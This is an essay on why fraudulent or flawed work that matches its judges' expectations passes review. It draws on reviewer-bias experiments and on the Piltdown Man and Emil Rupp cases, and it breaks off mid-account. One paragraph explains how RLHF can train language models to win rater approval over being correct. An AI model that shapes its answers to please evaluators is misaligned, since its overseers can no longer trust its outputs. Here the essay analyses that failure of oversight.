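# How work shaped to its judges' expectations escapes detection: scientific frauds and AI outputs

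## Why expected results get less scrutiny

Scientific fraud is the fabrication or falsification of research results. The main defence against both fraud and honest error is the judgement of experts who decide whether to accept the work. Several well-known frauds survived that judgement for years because their results matched what the experts expected. AI systems have a related problem. Companies train them partly on human approval, which can make them better at winning approval than at being right.

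The following terms apply to both scientific fraud and AI outputs. An *overseer* is anyone who judges the work, such as a journal reviewer, editor, supervisor, co-author, or person rating an AI system's answers. The *maker* is the human or machine that produces the work. The overseer's *prior* is what the overseer believed about the answer before seeing the work. *Tuned* output is work that has come to match the overseer's idea of good work, either because the maker intended it or through a selection process. A *false approval* occurs when an overseer accepts work that is wrong or fabricated.

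### What a reviewer sees

In peer review, a journal editor sends a manuscript to independent experts in the field and relies on their opinions to decide whether to publish it. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* puts the worldwide cost of peer review at about £1.9 billion a year, and cites evidence that reviewers of randomised trials miss most omissions in the reporting.

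Part of the trouble is that reviewers read a finished paper and rarely see the process evidence behind it, such as raw data, code, logs and intermediate files. *Peer review of clinical and translational research manuscripts* points out that journals seldom require authors to submit data and code, so a statistical reviewer can say whether the described method suits the question but cannot confirm that the authors carried it out correctly. In *Journal policies and editors' opinions on peer review*, 200 of 210 editors said they would support a reviewer who wanted the raw data, though about one in six of them wanted a compelling reason, and few outside journals with mandatory sharing would make acceptance depend on receiving the data. Reviewers also tend not to ask. Most of those interviewed for *Open science practices among early-career human-computer interaction researchers in the US* had never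 requested data or code, because the conferences they reviewed for did not require it.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and editor at the journal *Anaesthesia*, tried to measure how much this hides. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) examined 526 trials submitted to the journal between 2017 and 2020, relying on Carlisle's own judgement of which data were false. In 2019, the journal began asking more trials for a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. The fairest comparison is between all submissions before and after that change. The share of trials with spreadsheets rose from 5% to 65%, and the share in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29%. Over the whole period, Carlisle found false data in 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets (44%), and in 6 of the 373 with only a manuscript and supporting documents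 (2%). Those two groups are not comparable, because the journal at first requested spreadsheets only from trials that already looked suspicious, and later from the countries that submitted most.

Fabricated data can go unnoticed even when the spreadsheet is available. Carlisle noticed repeated runs of numbers in one spreadsheet only at the paper's fourth revision. The researchers then explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up.

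Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, re-examined 209 of the journal's submissions, a set that overlaps with Carlisle's. The journal had patient-level data for all 35 trials whose flaws would have justified retraction. On a standard checklist for risk of bias, 34% of these trials scored as high risk, against 44% of the trials with milder problems, so the manuscripts of the worst trials looked, if anything, slightly better. Of all the manuscripts, 84% offered no access to data.

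Authors will often hand data over when a journal asks. Bramley (2025), in *Ask, and it shall be given you*, requested it for 68 trials under review and got it for 59. For six trials, the request alone led authors to report errors in their own manuscripts. Authors are less forthcoming when a paper looks suspicious. Miyakawa, in *No raw data, no science*, describes asking for raw data on 41 manuscripts, typically because the results looked too beautiful to be true. Authors withdrew 21 of them without providing it.

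### How tuning empties a check

A check is useful only to the extent that bad work fails it more often than good work does. Suppose 10% of the papers submitted to a journal are bad, and reviewers accept 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 810 good papers and 20 bad ones are accepted. About 2.4% of accepted papers are then bad, compared with 10% of submissions, so readers have reason to trust the journal.

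Suppose the makers of bad papers learn what reviewers like, and their papers pass as often as good ones, 90% of the time. Review then accepts 810 good papers and 90 bad ones, so the share of bad papers is back at 10%, the same as before review. Reviewing has told the journal nothing about which papers are bad. If the tuned papers pass 99% of the time, the share rises to about 10.9%, and acceptance is slight evidence *against* a paper.

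Honest work has blemishes, such as a noisy measurement, a subgroup that did not respond, or a result the theory does not quite explain. Reviewers hold these against it, but invented data can omit them.

After a paper passes a check, the odds that it is bad equal the earlier odds multiplied by the pass rate of bad work divided by the pass rate of good work. In the first example, the odds start at 1 to 9, the ratio of pass rates is 0.2/0.9, and the odds fall to about 1 to 40. If bad work passes as often as good work, this ratio is 1 and the odds do not change, however strict the check feels to the people running it. Adding more reviewers of the same kind does not help, as the figures for a second, independent check show.

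| Pass rate of bad work | Bad share after one check | Bad share after two checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 11.9% |

In practice only some bad work is tuned to its judges' expectations. If half the bad papers are tuned and pass at 90%, while the other half pass at 20%, the bad share of accepted papers is about 6.4%. That still looks like an improvement on the 10% among submissions, but tuned papers make up about four fifths of the bad ones accepted, because the check mostly removes the untuned ones.

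### Experiments on reviewers

All this assumes that reviewers are more likely to pass flawed work when it fits their expectations. Psychologists and doctors have tested this assumption by sending reviewers deliberately altered manuscripts.

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, recruited 75 guest reviewers of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for their performance in class. Behaviourists were then resisting a claim that rewards undermine a child's own interest in a task. Each reviewer received a manuscript about an invented experiment on this question, involving preschool children, puzzles and toy prizes, with the same introduction and method. In one version, the rewarded children came out ahead after the rewards stopped. For another group of reviewers, Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves so that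 the rewarded children came out behind. Both versions reported a clear effect and differed only in which side it favoured.

Sixty-seven referees sent back reviews. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the method 4.2 on average when the results suited behaviourism and 2.4 when they did not. Their recommendations averaged 3.2 and 1.8, roughly the difference between accepting with moderate revisions and asking for major revisions or rejecting. They rated the relevance of the topic about equally (5.2 and 4.9). Another group, who saw no results, gave an average recommendation of 3.4, close to that of referees who saw welcome results, which suggests that the gap came mostly from referees marking down unwelcome results. One referee who saw welcome results had not seen the discussion section but wrote, "I don't see how it could be very far off the mark."

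Both versions of the paper contained the same typing error. The method section had eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the table of results showed twelve. The mistake was plainly visible and had nothing to do with which side the results favored, but only 25% of the referees who read welcome results pointed it out, compared with 71.4% of those who read unwelcome results.

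Given the group sizes, however, the contrast is between only about three people and ten, and Mahoney had not planned to measure it. The difference in method ratings only just reached significance. Referees of the same manuscript also disagreed widely about its method, with a reliability of 0.03 where they had predicted 0.69. Mahoney inferred the referees' beliefs from the journal they reviewed for, without asking them.

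Emerson, Leopold and colleagues ran a much larger test in 2008 and 2009 and published it in 2010. They invented a trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after joint and spine surgery, and wrote two versions of the paper, one in which a treatment worked better and one in which there was no difference. Both contained the same five deliberate errors in the same places. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, which covered the work when Leopold presented it, two orthopaedic journals had warned their reviewers that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, but the reviewers were not told when it did.

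Of 238 reviewers, 210 responded. They recommended publication of the positive version 97.3% of the time and of the no-difference version 80.0% of the time. They found an average of 0.41 of the five errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the no-difference version, so even the more careful readers missed more than four of the five on average. They also scored the identical methods section higher in the positive version, 8.24 against 7.53. The recommendation rates directly measure how often flawed work passes, the quantity used in the arithmetic above, and changing only the result raised it from 80% to 97%. The effect varied by journal. At one, the rates were 98% and 71%. At the other, Science News reports, they were 97% and 90%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

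This experiment shows that reviewers favor positive results as such, which is not quite what Mahoney tested. Surgeons were still debating which antibiotic regimen to use, so the reviewers had no shared expectation for the positive version to match. Reviewers may also be lenient for more superficial reasons. Povl Riis, a former editor of the *Danish Medical Journal*, told Science News about an older study in which Scandinavian reviewers read the same paper either in English or in their own language. They rated the English version as stronger and missed more of its planted errors.

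Two later experiments come closer to separating a preference for positive results from a preference for expected ones. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists short descriptions of hypothetical studies. In one, a grant of $8,000 raised the share of students completing a degree by either 6.6 or 1.1 percentage points, with the same standard error of 2.9. The economists rated studies with a null result (an effect close to zero) as 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published. When the description added that experts had forecast a large effect, the estimated chance of publication for a null result fell by a further 6.3 points. The penalty was no smaller when experts had forecast no effect, so null results did not benefit from matching the forecast. The forecasts also did not change the economists' own ratings of quality. Only 3.4% of those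 invited took part, and guessing a journal's decision is different from reviewing a paper.

In *Nudging accurate scientific communication*, participants stated their preference between two experiments. Those who thought the hypothesis was as likely to be true as false still preferred an experiment with a positive result, by 0.37 on the preference scale, about as much as they preferred one with a large sample. Each step up a five-point scale of belief in the hypothesis added another 0.29 to the preference for a positive result. Participants seem to favor positive results in general, and to favor them more when they expect them.

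How much this matters in everyday reviewing is less clear. Discover magazine described a preregistered field experiment in psychology that tested peer review with dummy submissions, and noted that the few earlier studies with similar designs had generally found larger effects. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed real manuscripts and found no statistically significant advantage for positive results. Their estimated odds of publication were 1.30 times as high, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.96, which is compatible with either no bias or a lot of it. Among the *Anaesthesia* submissions, Bramley and colleagues found that trials whose main result matched their authors' expectations made up 56% of the published papers and 68% of the rest, though only 18 papers were published. None of these three studies measured whether reviewers overlook more errors in results they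 like, which is what matters for the survival of a fraud. The evidence that they do comes mainly from Mahoney's typing error and the antibiotic trial.

### When leniency is reasonable

Some leniency toward expected results makes sense. Suppose a reviewer is 90% sure, with good reason, that the answer to some question is yes. Suppose also that one study in ten is sloppy, and that careful studies report the truth while sloppy ones report yes or no with equal probability. A paper that reports yes then has about a 6% chance of being sloppy, and a paper that reports no has about a 36% chance, so a reviewer with limited time does better to spend it on the surprising paper.

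Reviewers do not seem to reason that carefully. In a second experiment by Chopra and colleagues, PhD students and early-career researchers judged null results to be much less precisely estimated than significant ones, although the precision was the same. But even if a reviewer gets the probabilities right, saving the hard questions for surprising papers will not catch fabricated studies made by people who know what the reviewer believes. If such studies replace the sloppy ones, they will all report yes. A paper that reports yes will then have an 11% chance of being fake, but the reviewer will put the hard questions only to honest people, because none of the papers that report no are fake.

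### Two routes to tuned work

The fabricator in that example means to deceive. He or she learns what the overseers believe from their papers, letters, or objections to an earlier draft, and supplies results that match.

Work can also come to match its judges' expectations without anyone intending to deceive, when a process keeps whatever won approval and drops the rest. A scientist who rechecks only unwelcome results will miss the mistakes that produce welcome ones. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites an analysis of scientific papers in which 96% of the statistical errors favoured the authors' hypothesis. In the trials that Bramley and colleagues examined, results just inside the conventional threshold for statistical significance were far more common than results just outside it. Researchers would produce this pattern if they tried several analyses and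 reported the one that gave a significant result, and many of them may believe in the analysis they report.

Selection can also act on whole laboratories. In Smaldino and McElreath's model, research groups whose methods yield more publishable findings have more successors, so careless methods spread even though no one in the model tries to cheat. *Open science and modified funding lotteries* notes that the model left out the corrective role of peer review and assumed that a novel, positive result could always be published. The paper considers this simplification probably reasonable, given how many reviewed findings have failed to replicate.

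AI developers use selection of this kind on purpose. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, a language model writes several answers to the same request and people say which they prefer. Since no one could rate the millions of answers that training requires, the developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict the ratings. It scores each answer, and the gap between two scores predicts how often people will choose one answer over the other. In the usual formula, a gap of zero means an even split and a gap of 2 means that about 88% of people would choose the higher-scoring answer. The developers then adjust the language model over many rounds to produce higher-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Because the score predicts raters' approval, if raters cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one, or prefer the wrong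 one because it agrees with them, the reward model learns to make the same mistakes and training pushes the language model toward them.

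## Piltdown Man, 1912 to 1953: a fossil made to fit a theory

In December 1912, Charles Dawson and Arthur Smith Woodward announced a new human ancestor to the Geological Society of London. Dawson was a Sussex solicitor and amateur fossil collector, and Smith Woodward was Keeper of Geology at what is now the Natural History Museum. They had pieces of a thick but human-looking braincase, half of an ape-like lower jaw, flint tools and the fossils of extinct animals, all from a gravel pit near the village of Piltdown. Smith Woodward named the ancestor *Eoanthropus dawsoni*, meaning "Dawson's dawn man". The skull was human and the jaw came from an orangutan, but nobody proved this for about forty years.

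### What the experts expected

Fossils of early humans were scarce in 1912, and England had none comparable to the massive jaw found near Heidelberg in 1907. According to the British Geological Survey's *Piltdown Man forgery*, Dawson set out to find an English equivalent. In his first letter to Smith Woodward about the skull, he promised that it would "rival" the German find in solidity, and when he handed over the pieces in May 1912 he asked, "How's that for Heidelberg?"

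Many anatomists also believed that the human brain had grown large before the face and jaws lost their ape-like form. Dawson knew the field well. In *New genetic and morphological evidence suggests a single hoaxer created ‘Piltdown man’*, De Groote, Girdland Flink and colleagues (2016) argue that he would have known what British scientists wanted in a missing link: a large brain, an ape-like face and jaws, and heavily fossilised bones. In *The Elimination of Piltdown Man*, Hazell (1959) wrote that the find matched both Darwin's prediction and what anthropologists were convinced would turn up.

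The forgery was hard to fault because anyone who expected an ancestor with a human head and an ape's jaw had no reason to worry that the two did not seem to belong together.

### How the forger prepared the bones

The jaw was missing the condyle, the knob that hinges it to the skull, and the front, where its two halves meet at the chin. These were the parts most likely to expose the fraud, and without them nobody could measure whether the jaw fitted the skull.

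Anatomists were sure to look at the remaining molars. Human molars wear flat and apes' normally do not, so the forger filed them flat. CT scans by De Groote's team suggest that the forger removed the molars to work on them and set them back with putty. The forger also stained the jaw to match the skull and packed gravel into cavities in several bones. In Scientific American's *Solving the Piltdown Man Scientific Fraud*, De Groote points out that the gravel would have made the bones heavier, like fossils.

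*Further Contributions to the Solution of the Piltdown Problem* (Weiner, Le Gros Clark and colleagues, 1955) lists the arguments that had made the find persuasive. They included the flat molars, the matching colour, and the short distance between the pieces in the gravel, all of which the forger had arranged.

The forger may have planted the canine tooth found in 1913 to answer criticism. Smith Woodward had given his reconstruction a large, ape-like canine. Arthur Keith, an anatomist at the Royal College of Surgeons, thought the teeth should be human in size, and ridiculed the reconstruction at a congress on 11 August. On 30 August Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French priest who was digging with Dawson and Smith Woodward, found a canine very like the one in the reconstruction. The dental anatomist Arthur Underwood wrote that it was "absolutely as modelled at the British Museum", and many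 critics fell silent. De Groote and colleagues think the tooth looks like a direct response to Keith, but leave open whether the forger had planned the whole sequence beforehand.

The forger also made a bad mistake with the canine. It was heavily worn, but it had the wide pulp cavity of a young tooth that had barely come through. A dentist, C. W. Lyne, pointed this out in 1916. Hazell records that Underwood scornfully opposed him, and Keith sided with Underwood. Lyne suggested that it might be an unusually large milk tooth, and did not suspect a fake. The forger had filed through into the pulp cavity and plugged the hole. Early examiners mistook the plug for secondary dentine, which a living tooth lays down in response to long wear, so it seemed to confirm that the wear was natural.

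### The doubters and the second site

Some anatomists saw from the start that the jaw was an ape's. At the 1912 meeting, David Waterston of King's College London said it was identical to a chimpanzee's. He later compared joining it to the skull with attaching a chimpanzee's foot to a human leg, according to Scientific American's *Piltdown Man and the Dualist Contention*. Gerrit Miller, a mammal specialist at the United States National Museum, showed in 1915 that a chimpanzee jaw broken in the right places looked almost the same. He wrote of the missing parts that "Deliberate malice would hardly have been more successful than the hazards of deposition".

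Miller did not allege malice in print. He and the other doubters, known as dualists, took both bones for genuine fossils and supposed that a human and an extinct ape had ended up in the same gravel. But nobody had found a fossil ape of that age in England, although Miller replied in *Jaw of Piltdown Man* that the fossil record was too patchy to rule one out. The dualists also had no good explanation for why an ape would have flat molars, or why its jaw lay within a yard of a piece of the skull. Smith Woodward's theory that the bones came from a single creature explained all of this more simply.

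In 1915 Dawson wrote to Smith Woodward that he had found more remains in a field about two miles away. They included skull fragments and a molar like those in the jaw. Dawson died in August 1916, and Smith Woodward announced the finds the following February. Evans recalls in *Farewell to Piltdown* that the finds converted many of the doubters.

The second find was strong evidence that the human skull and ape's jaw had not come together by accident. If the chance of that happening at one site were one in a hundred, the chance of it happening at two unrelated sites would be one in ten thousand. But the find was no evidence against forgery, which hardly anyone was considering, because anyone who had an orangutan's jaw and a human skull could supply two sites as easily as one.

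Its *provenance*, the record of where the finds came from and who had handled them, was also very sparse. Dawson never gave the exact location. Aleš Hrdlička, an anthropologist in Washington, examined the fossils in 1922 and was troubled by how alike the molars from the two sites were. He wondered whether the second molar had really come from the first site. Smith Woodward replied eleven years later. His evidence, quoted by Hawks in *Scientists doubted the Piltdown hoax from the beginning*, was a postcard from Dawson announcing the discovery. The find that was meant to confirm Dawson's first one independently therefore rested on Dawson's own word.

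Hrdlička's suspicion was close to the truth. *The Solution of the Piltdown Problem* (Weiner, Oakley and Le Gros Clark, 1953) concluded that the second-site molar almost certainly came from the first jaw and that one of the skull fragments probably came from the first skull.

### Plaster casts

The museum kept the originals locked away, so most researchers had to work from plaster casts. A cast reproduces a tooth's shape, but nobody can drill into it to see how deep the stain goes, or X-ray its pulp cavity. Even Keith began with casts, and Evans thought the story might have gone differently if he had received the bones themselves. William Pycraft, a zoologist at the museum, and other supporters used their access to the originals to dismiss critics who lacked it.

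Restricted access cannot fully explain why the fraud went undetected. Smith Woodward had the originals for years. Henry Fairfield Osborn, head of the American Museum of Natural History, at first had doubts and cited Miller's work in a book, but became a prominent supporter after he saw the fossils in London. Hrdlička also saw them, and suspected only that the labels had been mixed up.

Even those who could handle the original fossils did not test them. Nobody measured how much organic matter the jaw retained until 1953, although a high nitrogen content had helped to discredit a supposed fossil jaw from Abbeville in 1863. Evans concluded that scientists could have exposed the fraud in 1912. That may be too harsh, since specialists had long distrusted organic content as a guide to age, and curators were reluctant to drill into unique specimens.

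There were few records of the excavation to examine either. According to *Events Reconsidered*, a chapter of Joseph Weiner's book on the forgery, no diaries or notebooks of the dig exist, and nobody kept a complete list of the finds as they were dug up.

### How the fraud came out

Other fossils made Piltdown look strange long before anyone showed that it was false. During the 1920s and 1930s, excavators in China, Java and Africa found early human relatives, and none had a human braincase with an ape's jaw. Hazell describes the reverse pattern, with jaws and teeth close to those of modern people and the rest of the skull primitive. Smith Woodward suggested that early humans had eastern and western varieties. Meanwhile, the geologist Francis Edmunds had mapped the Piltdown gravel and found it much younger than Dawson had claimed. An ape-jawed human now seemed to have lived alongside modern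 humans. Some anthropologists set Piltdown aside as a puzzle they could not solve.

In 1949 Kenneth Oakley, a geologist at the museum, tried a chemical test. Buried bone slowly absorbs fluorine from groundwater. A fluorine reading can show whether bones from the same deposit have been buried for similar lengths of time, but it can't give their age in years because the rate of absorption varies from place to place. *The quest for an absolute chronology in human prehistory* (Goodrum and Olson, 2009) traces the method to work by Emile Rivière and Adolphe Carnot in France in the 1890s. Oakley improved it and brought it into wide use.

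The first chemical test of the Piltdown bones showed that they contained very little fluorine. According to the Natural History Museum, Oakley concluded that they were at most 50,000 years old, far too young for a missing link. The skull and the jaw gave similar readings, which seemed to support the view that they came from one creature. But with samples of less than 10 milligrams, the method was too imprecise to tell a fossil from a modern bone. The test therefore did not reveal the fraud, though it made the supposed creature even harder for experts to explain.

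In 1953 Weiner, an anthropologist at Oxford, learned that the museum had no record of exactly where the second site was. He thought it unbelievable that the skull and jaw came from a single creature or that they had been mixed by chance, so he considered whether someone had faked the jaw. He filed down and stained some chimpanzee teeth, and they looked remarkably like the Piltdown ones. Weiner took the idea to Wilfrid Le Gros Clark, the professor of anatomy at Oxford, and then to Oakley.

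The teeth showed signs of filing. The molars had sharp edges where natural wear leaves a bevel, and fine scratches were visible under a microscope. Natural wear leaves the soft dentine lower than the harder enamel around it, but large areas of dentine on the Piltdown molars were level with the enamel. Le Gros Clark found nothing similar in 137 ape jaws and 200 human ones.

The museum also allowed larger samples for a more accurate fluorine test, and a colleague measured nitrogen, which bone loses as its protein decays. An old bone should be high in fluorine and low in nitrogen. These are the results that Weiner and colleagues published in 1953:

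| Sample | Fluorine | Nitrogen |
|---|---|---|
| Piltdown skull, first site | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Piltdown jaw | below 0.03% | 3.9% |
| Piltdown canine | below 0.03% | 5.1% |
| Molar from the second site | below 0.01% | 4.2% |
| Modern chimpanzee molar | below 0.06% | 3.2% |

The jaw contained nearly as much nitrogen as fresh bone (4.1%), so it was essentially modern. Its stain was also suspicious. Dawson had said that he dipped the first skull pieces in a chromium compound to harden them. Skull pieces dug up later in 1912 contained no chromium, as expected. The jaw was also dug up later, with Smith Woodward watching, but it contained chromium, so someone must have stained it before burying it.

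By 1955 the investigators had concluded that every find had been planted. One group of elephant teeth had probably come from Tunisia.

### Why chemistry succeeded

The forger had prepared the bones for people who would look at them, handle them and X-ray them. Hardly anyone in 1912 was measuring fluorine or nitrogen in fossils, so the forger had no reason to get their levels right. These levels were *side details*, properties of the work that its maker had not shaped for the overseer. Measuring them also did not depend on the chemist's views about human evolution, whereas an anatomist had to judge whether each feature was human or ape-like, and the theory allowed for both.

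But chemistry was only partly responsible for exposing the fraud. The 1949 test did not reveal that the jaw was fake, and the 1953 team thought the skull was a genuine fossil, perhaps tens of thousands of years old, when it was probably medieval. The anatomy was the team's main reason for re-examining everything. The scratches and odd wear had been visible since 1912, but by 1953 someone was asking whether the bones were fake. Le Gros Clark gave several reasons why nobody had seriously asked this before, including that experienced palaeontologists had reported finding the jaw and canine in the gravel themselves.

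### The case against Dawson

De Groote and colleagues re-examined the bones in 2016 to find out how many animals and how many forgers were involved. They scanned the boundary between enamel and dentine inside the molars, which filing the surface does not change, and all three molars matched orangutans. They also recovered a short stretch of mitochondrial DNA from the canine and from the second-site molar. The two sequences were identical and pointed to an orangutan from Borneo. Because maternal relatives share this kind of DNA, the match is consistent with a single animal but does not prove there was only one. The team could not get DNA from the jaw, and linked it to the other teeth by their shape and stage of growth. They thought it highly likely that all the ape material came from one orangutan.

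The human bones came from at least two people, but De Groote and colleagues could not recover usable DNA from them or date them reliably. Bones from both sites had the same sort of putty, and gravel held in place with small pebbles. The team takes this as evidence of a single forger, most likely Dawson. The consistent workmanship suggests that one person prepared the bones, but it cannot show whether someone else supplied them or knew about the fraud.

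The evidence that Dawson was the forger is circumstantial but strong. Nothing turned up at Piltdown when he was absent, and no significant fossils appeared there after his death. He is also the only person known to be connected with the second site. De Groote attributes at least 38 forgeries to him. The British Geological Survey lists fourteen other people who have been accused. One of them, the museum volunteer Martin Hinton, left behind a trunk of stained bones and teeth, but no known evidence links him to the second site. Chris Stringer, a member of the 2016 team, says in Archaeology's *Piltdown's Lone Forger* (2016) that Dawson very probably had the orangutan jaw used for both sites.

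Dawson's motive is less certain. In 1909 he complained to Smith Woodward, "I have been waiting for the big 'find' which never seems to come along". His supporters nominated him for the Royal Society after the Piltdown announcement, but he died without being elected. De Groote's team checked whether two London collections were missing an orangutan specimen that could have supplied the jaw, and found none missing.

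## Emil Rupp and Einstein, 1926 to 1935: data revised until the theorist was satisfied

In 1926 Albert Einstein asked Emil Rupp, a young physicist at Heidelberg, to do two experiments on how atoms emit light. Over the following weeks, Einstein wrote to him about what the theory predicted and which of his numbers did not fit, and Rupp kept sending new numbers until they did. Rupp could learn from these letters what Einstein would accept, whereas whoever forged the Piltdown bones had to work out what the experts would accept. The historian Jeroen van Dongen reconstructed the exchange from the letters in *Emil Rupp, Albert Einstein and the Canal Ray Experiments on Wave-Particle Duality* (2007) and concluded that Rupp had forged the results.

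### Gradual or instant emission

According to the wave theory of light, an atom emits light gradually, as a train of waves. Einstein had argued since 1905 that light also comes in separate packets of energy, now called photons, and by 1926 experiments strongly supported him. But if an atom releases each packet in an instant, it is hard to explain why light behaves like a long wave when it interferes with itself.

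Canal rays seemed to offer a way to measure how long an atom takes to emit light. An electric discharge in a tube of thin gas drives ions towards a metal plate with a hole, or canal, in it. Some pass through it into a near-vacuum and form a beam that glows for a short distance. The atoms in the beam travel at hundreds of kilometres per second, so an atom that takes even a billionth of a second to emit light moves a fraction of a millimetre in that time.

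Rupp studied this light with an interferometer, which splits light into two beams, sends them along paths of different lengths and recombines them. If the waves still line up, they form a pattern of bright and dark fringes. The largest path difference that still produces fringes is the light's *coherence length*. Rupp judged the fringes by eye, in very faint light, and reported coherence lengths of 62 cm for mercury and 15.2 cm for hydrogen. Physicists expected no more than about 3.5 cm from hydrogen, even with the gas at rest.

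In March 1926 Einstein proposed the *wire grid experiment*, in which the atoms would pass behind a row of fine wires. If an atom emitted light over time, the wires would chop its wave train into pieces separated by gaps of the same length. When one beam's path was longer than the other's by exactly one piece, the pieces in each beam would meet the gaps in the other and the fringes would vanish. At twice that difference, the pieces would line up again and the fringes would return. Einstein thought the grid would not make the fringes vanish and return if emission was instantaneous. He calculated that the pieces would be about 6 cm long for hydrogen, so the experiment needed light with a coherence length well above 6 cm, which Rupp claimed to have.

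Einstein at first expected steady fringes, and so instant emission. He changed his mind while trying to understand how Rupp had seen any fringes at all. In Rupp's original apparatus a lens stood where the grid would go. Because of the Doppler effect, the wavelength of light from a moving atom depends on the direction in which the light leaves. Light leaving at different angles should therefore have formed slightly different fringe patterns, which would have blurred together. Einstein worked out that turning one of the interferometer's mirrors by a tiny angle would remove the blur. He also saw that, with the mirror turned, the two sets of interfering waves must have left the same atom at different points along its path, and so at different times. In this *rotated mirror experiment*, fringes would show that emission takes time.

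Rupp had never mentioned turning a mirror, but he had reported fringes. Einstein concluded that Rupp must have turned one by accident and had already confirmed the wave theory. In April Einstein wrote to the physicist Paul Ehrenfest that Rupp had probably done the decisive experiment without knowing it. Van Dongen thinks this is one reason Einstein came to expect the wave result. If so, Rupp's earlier data, which were equally impossible, helped create the expectation that his later data met.

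### The letters of spring 1926

Einstein first wrote to Rupp on 20 March, offering him the grid experiment and asking how he had avoided the Doppler blurring. Rupp accepted three days later and explained that he had found his coherence lengths "purely empirically, by moving the slits and lenses around". Einstein described the mirror rotation on 31 March, but Rupp still attributed his results to the slits.

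Rupp's first data from the grid, on 29 April, showed fringes that faded and returned, but at twice the predicted distances. On 5 May Einstein explained the mirror again and added that it was "as good as certain" that everything would follow the wave theory. Four days later he sent Rupp a draft of his theoretical paper, so Rupp now had both the expected answer and the formulas for calculating it.

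On 14 May Rupp reported that he had more or less finished the grid experiment, but that with a finer grid the fringes did not fade and return at all. Einstein replied on 18 May that this was in "flagrant contradiction to the theory", and advised him to study the theory more closely. By 20 May Rupp had new data in which the finer grid produced the missing variation. He said he had redone the experiment before Einstein's letter arrived. He attributed the improvement to moving a slit closer to the beam, which according to the theory should have made no difference.

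The next day Einstein wrote back that the results still did not confirm the theory. One of his checks is easy to follow. An atom moving at speed *v* takes a time *b*/*v* to travel from one opening in the grid to the next, where *b* is the distance between them. In that time light travels a distance *bc*/*v*, where *c* is the speed of light. The fringes should therefore be sharpest each time the path difference grows by *bc*/*v*. Rupp had described a grid with a spacing of 0.01 cm and atoms moving at 1.9 × 10⁷ cm per second, so the distance should have been

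0.01 × (3 × 10¹⁰) / (1.9 × 10⁷) ≈ 16 cm.

Rupp had reported 30 cm. His result for the finer grid was also wrong. He said its lines were five times closer together, so the distance should have been one fifth as long, but in his data it was only halved.

In the same letter, Einstein suggested how Rupp might account for the 30 cm. If the wires and the openings were each 0.01 cm wide, the openings would be 0.02 cm apart, and the theory would predict about 32 cm. On 31 May Rupp replied that this was what he had meant, although his description of the grid was still ambiguous. He called the figure for the finer grid a slip of the pen. He now meant that grid to be only twice as fine as the first, which would explain why the distance had only halved, but he misplaced the decimal point in the correction. He also sent a new set of data, taken with what he described as the purest canal-ray light, which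 agreed with the theory apart from another discrepancy of a factor of ten.

Rupp and Einstein exchanged two more letters about the grid. On 1 June Rupp wrote that he might have left out a zero. On 3 June Einstein called the results of 31 May a "convincing confirmation of the theory".

The Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 15* calls the correspondence "peculiar" because Rupp answered each criticism within days with results that matched Einstein's expectations. Einstein had checked the numbers carefully and found real errors, but he was checking them against formulas that Rupp also had. Einstein's letters taught Rupp to use those formulas correctly, and after that Rupp could produce numbers that passed without measuring anything.

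### Einstein's mistake in Rupp's data

On 15 June Rupp reported on the rotated mirror. For his apparatus, Einstein's formula gave an angle of about 0.00045 radians, which meant turning the adjusting screw by about 38 degrees. Rupp wrote that the fringes were bright and sharp between 30 and 40 degrees and had almost disappeared by 45. He said he had repeated the experiment four or five times over three nights, and that when he reversed the beam, he had to turn the mirror the other way, as the theory required.

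Rupp's published diagram, however, showed the mirror turning in the wrong direction. The beam's motion slightly stretches the waves from one side of the beam and compresses those from the other. The fringes stay sharp only if the path difference contains the same number of wavelengths across the beam, so it has to be slightly longer for the stretched waves. Turning the mirror the way Rupp drew it doubles the mismatch.

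Einstein had made the same mistake. The Einstein Papers Project's *On Light Emitted by Canal Rays* explains that his equations were correct, but that he drew the mirror turning clockwise in a diagram when it should have turned counterclockwise. The diagram was already in the draft he sent Rupp on 9 May.

The wrong diagram was probably more than a slip in copying Einstein's drawing, because Rupp also presented the direction as something he had observed repeatedly, and emphasised that it reversed with the beam. If he had turned the mirror, he would have found that the fringes sharpened in the opposite direction, and he could have corrected Einstein's drawing. Van Dongen concludes that Rupp never saw the effect and reported what he took to be Einstein's prediction.

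An overseer's mistake can therefore be useful evidence, because invented data may repeat a mistake that real data would contradict. Einstein would have had trouble noticing his own mistake, since the direction Rupp reported matched Einstein's drawing. The Munich physicists Walther Gerlach and Eduard Rüchardt used it as evidence against Rupp in 1935, after he had lost his job.

### Atkinson's objection

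Robert Atkinson, a British spectroscopist, published a much simpler objection on 18 June 1926. The atoms in any gas move at random, which slightly changes the wavelength of the light each one emits. The fringe patterns from different atoms then drift apart as the path difference grows. For this reason, hydrogen at rest could produce fringes only up to a path difference of about 3.5 cm. Accelerating the atoms in one direction would not remove their random motion, so a hydrogen beam could not do better, but Rupp had claimed 15.2 cm. The Doppler effect of the beam's motion should have reduced the limit further. Atkinson argued that slits narrow enough to prevent this would have left too little light to see the fringes.

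Rupp now told Einstein that he had turned a mirror during the original work after all. By August he was saying he had done so "unknowingly", and Einstein agreed that nothing else could explain the results. But turning a mirror can correct only a shift that changes steadily across the beam, not the random motion of the atoms. Einstein pointed this out on 5 November, when he removed a sentence from Rupp's manuscript that said otherwise. He added that he could not see how such long coherence lengths were possible. Rupp agreed that they were puzzling, and suggested that the electric field or the cooling of the canal might have reduced the atoms' sideways motion.

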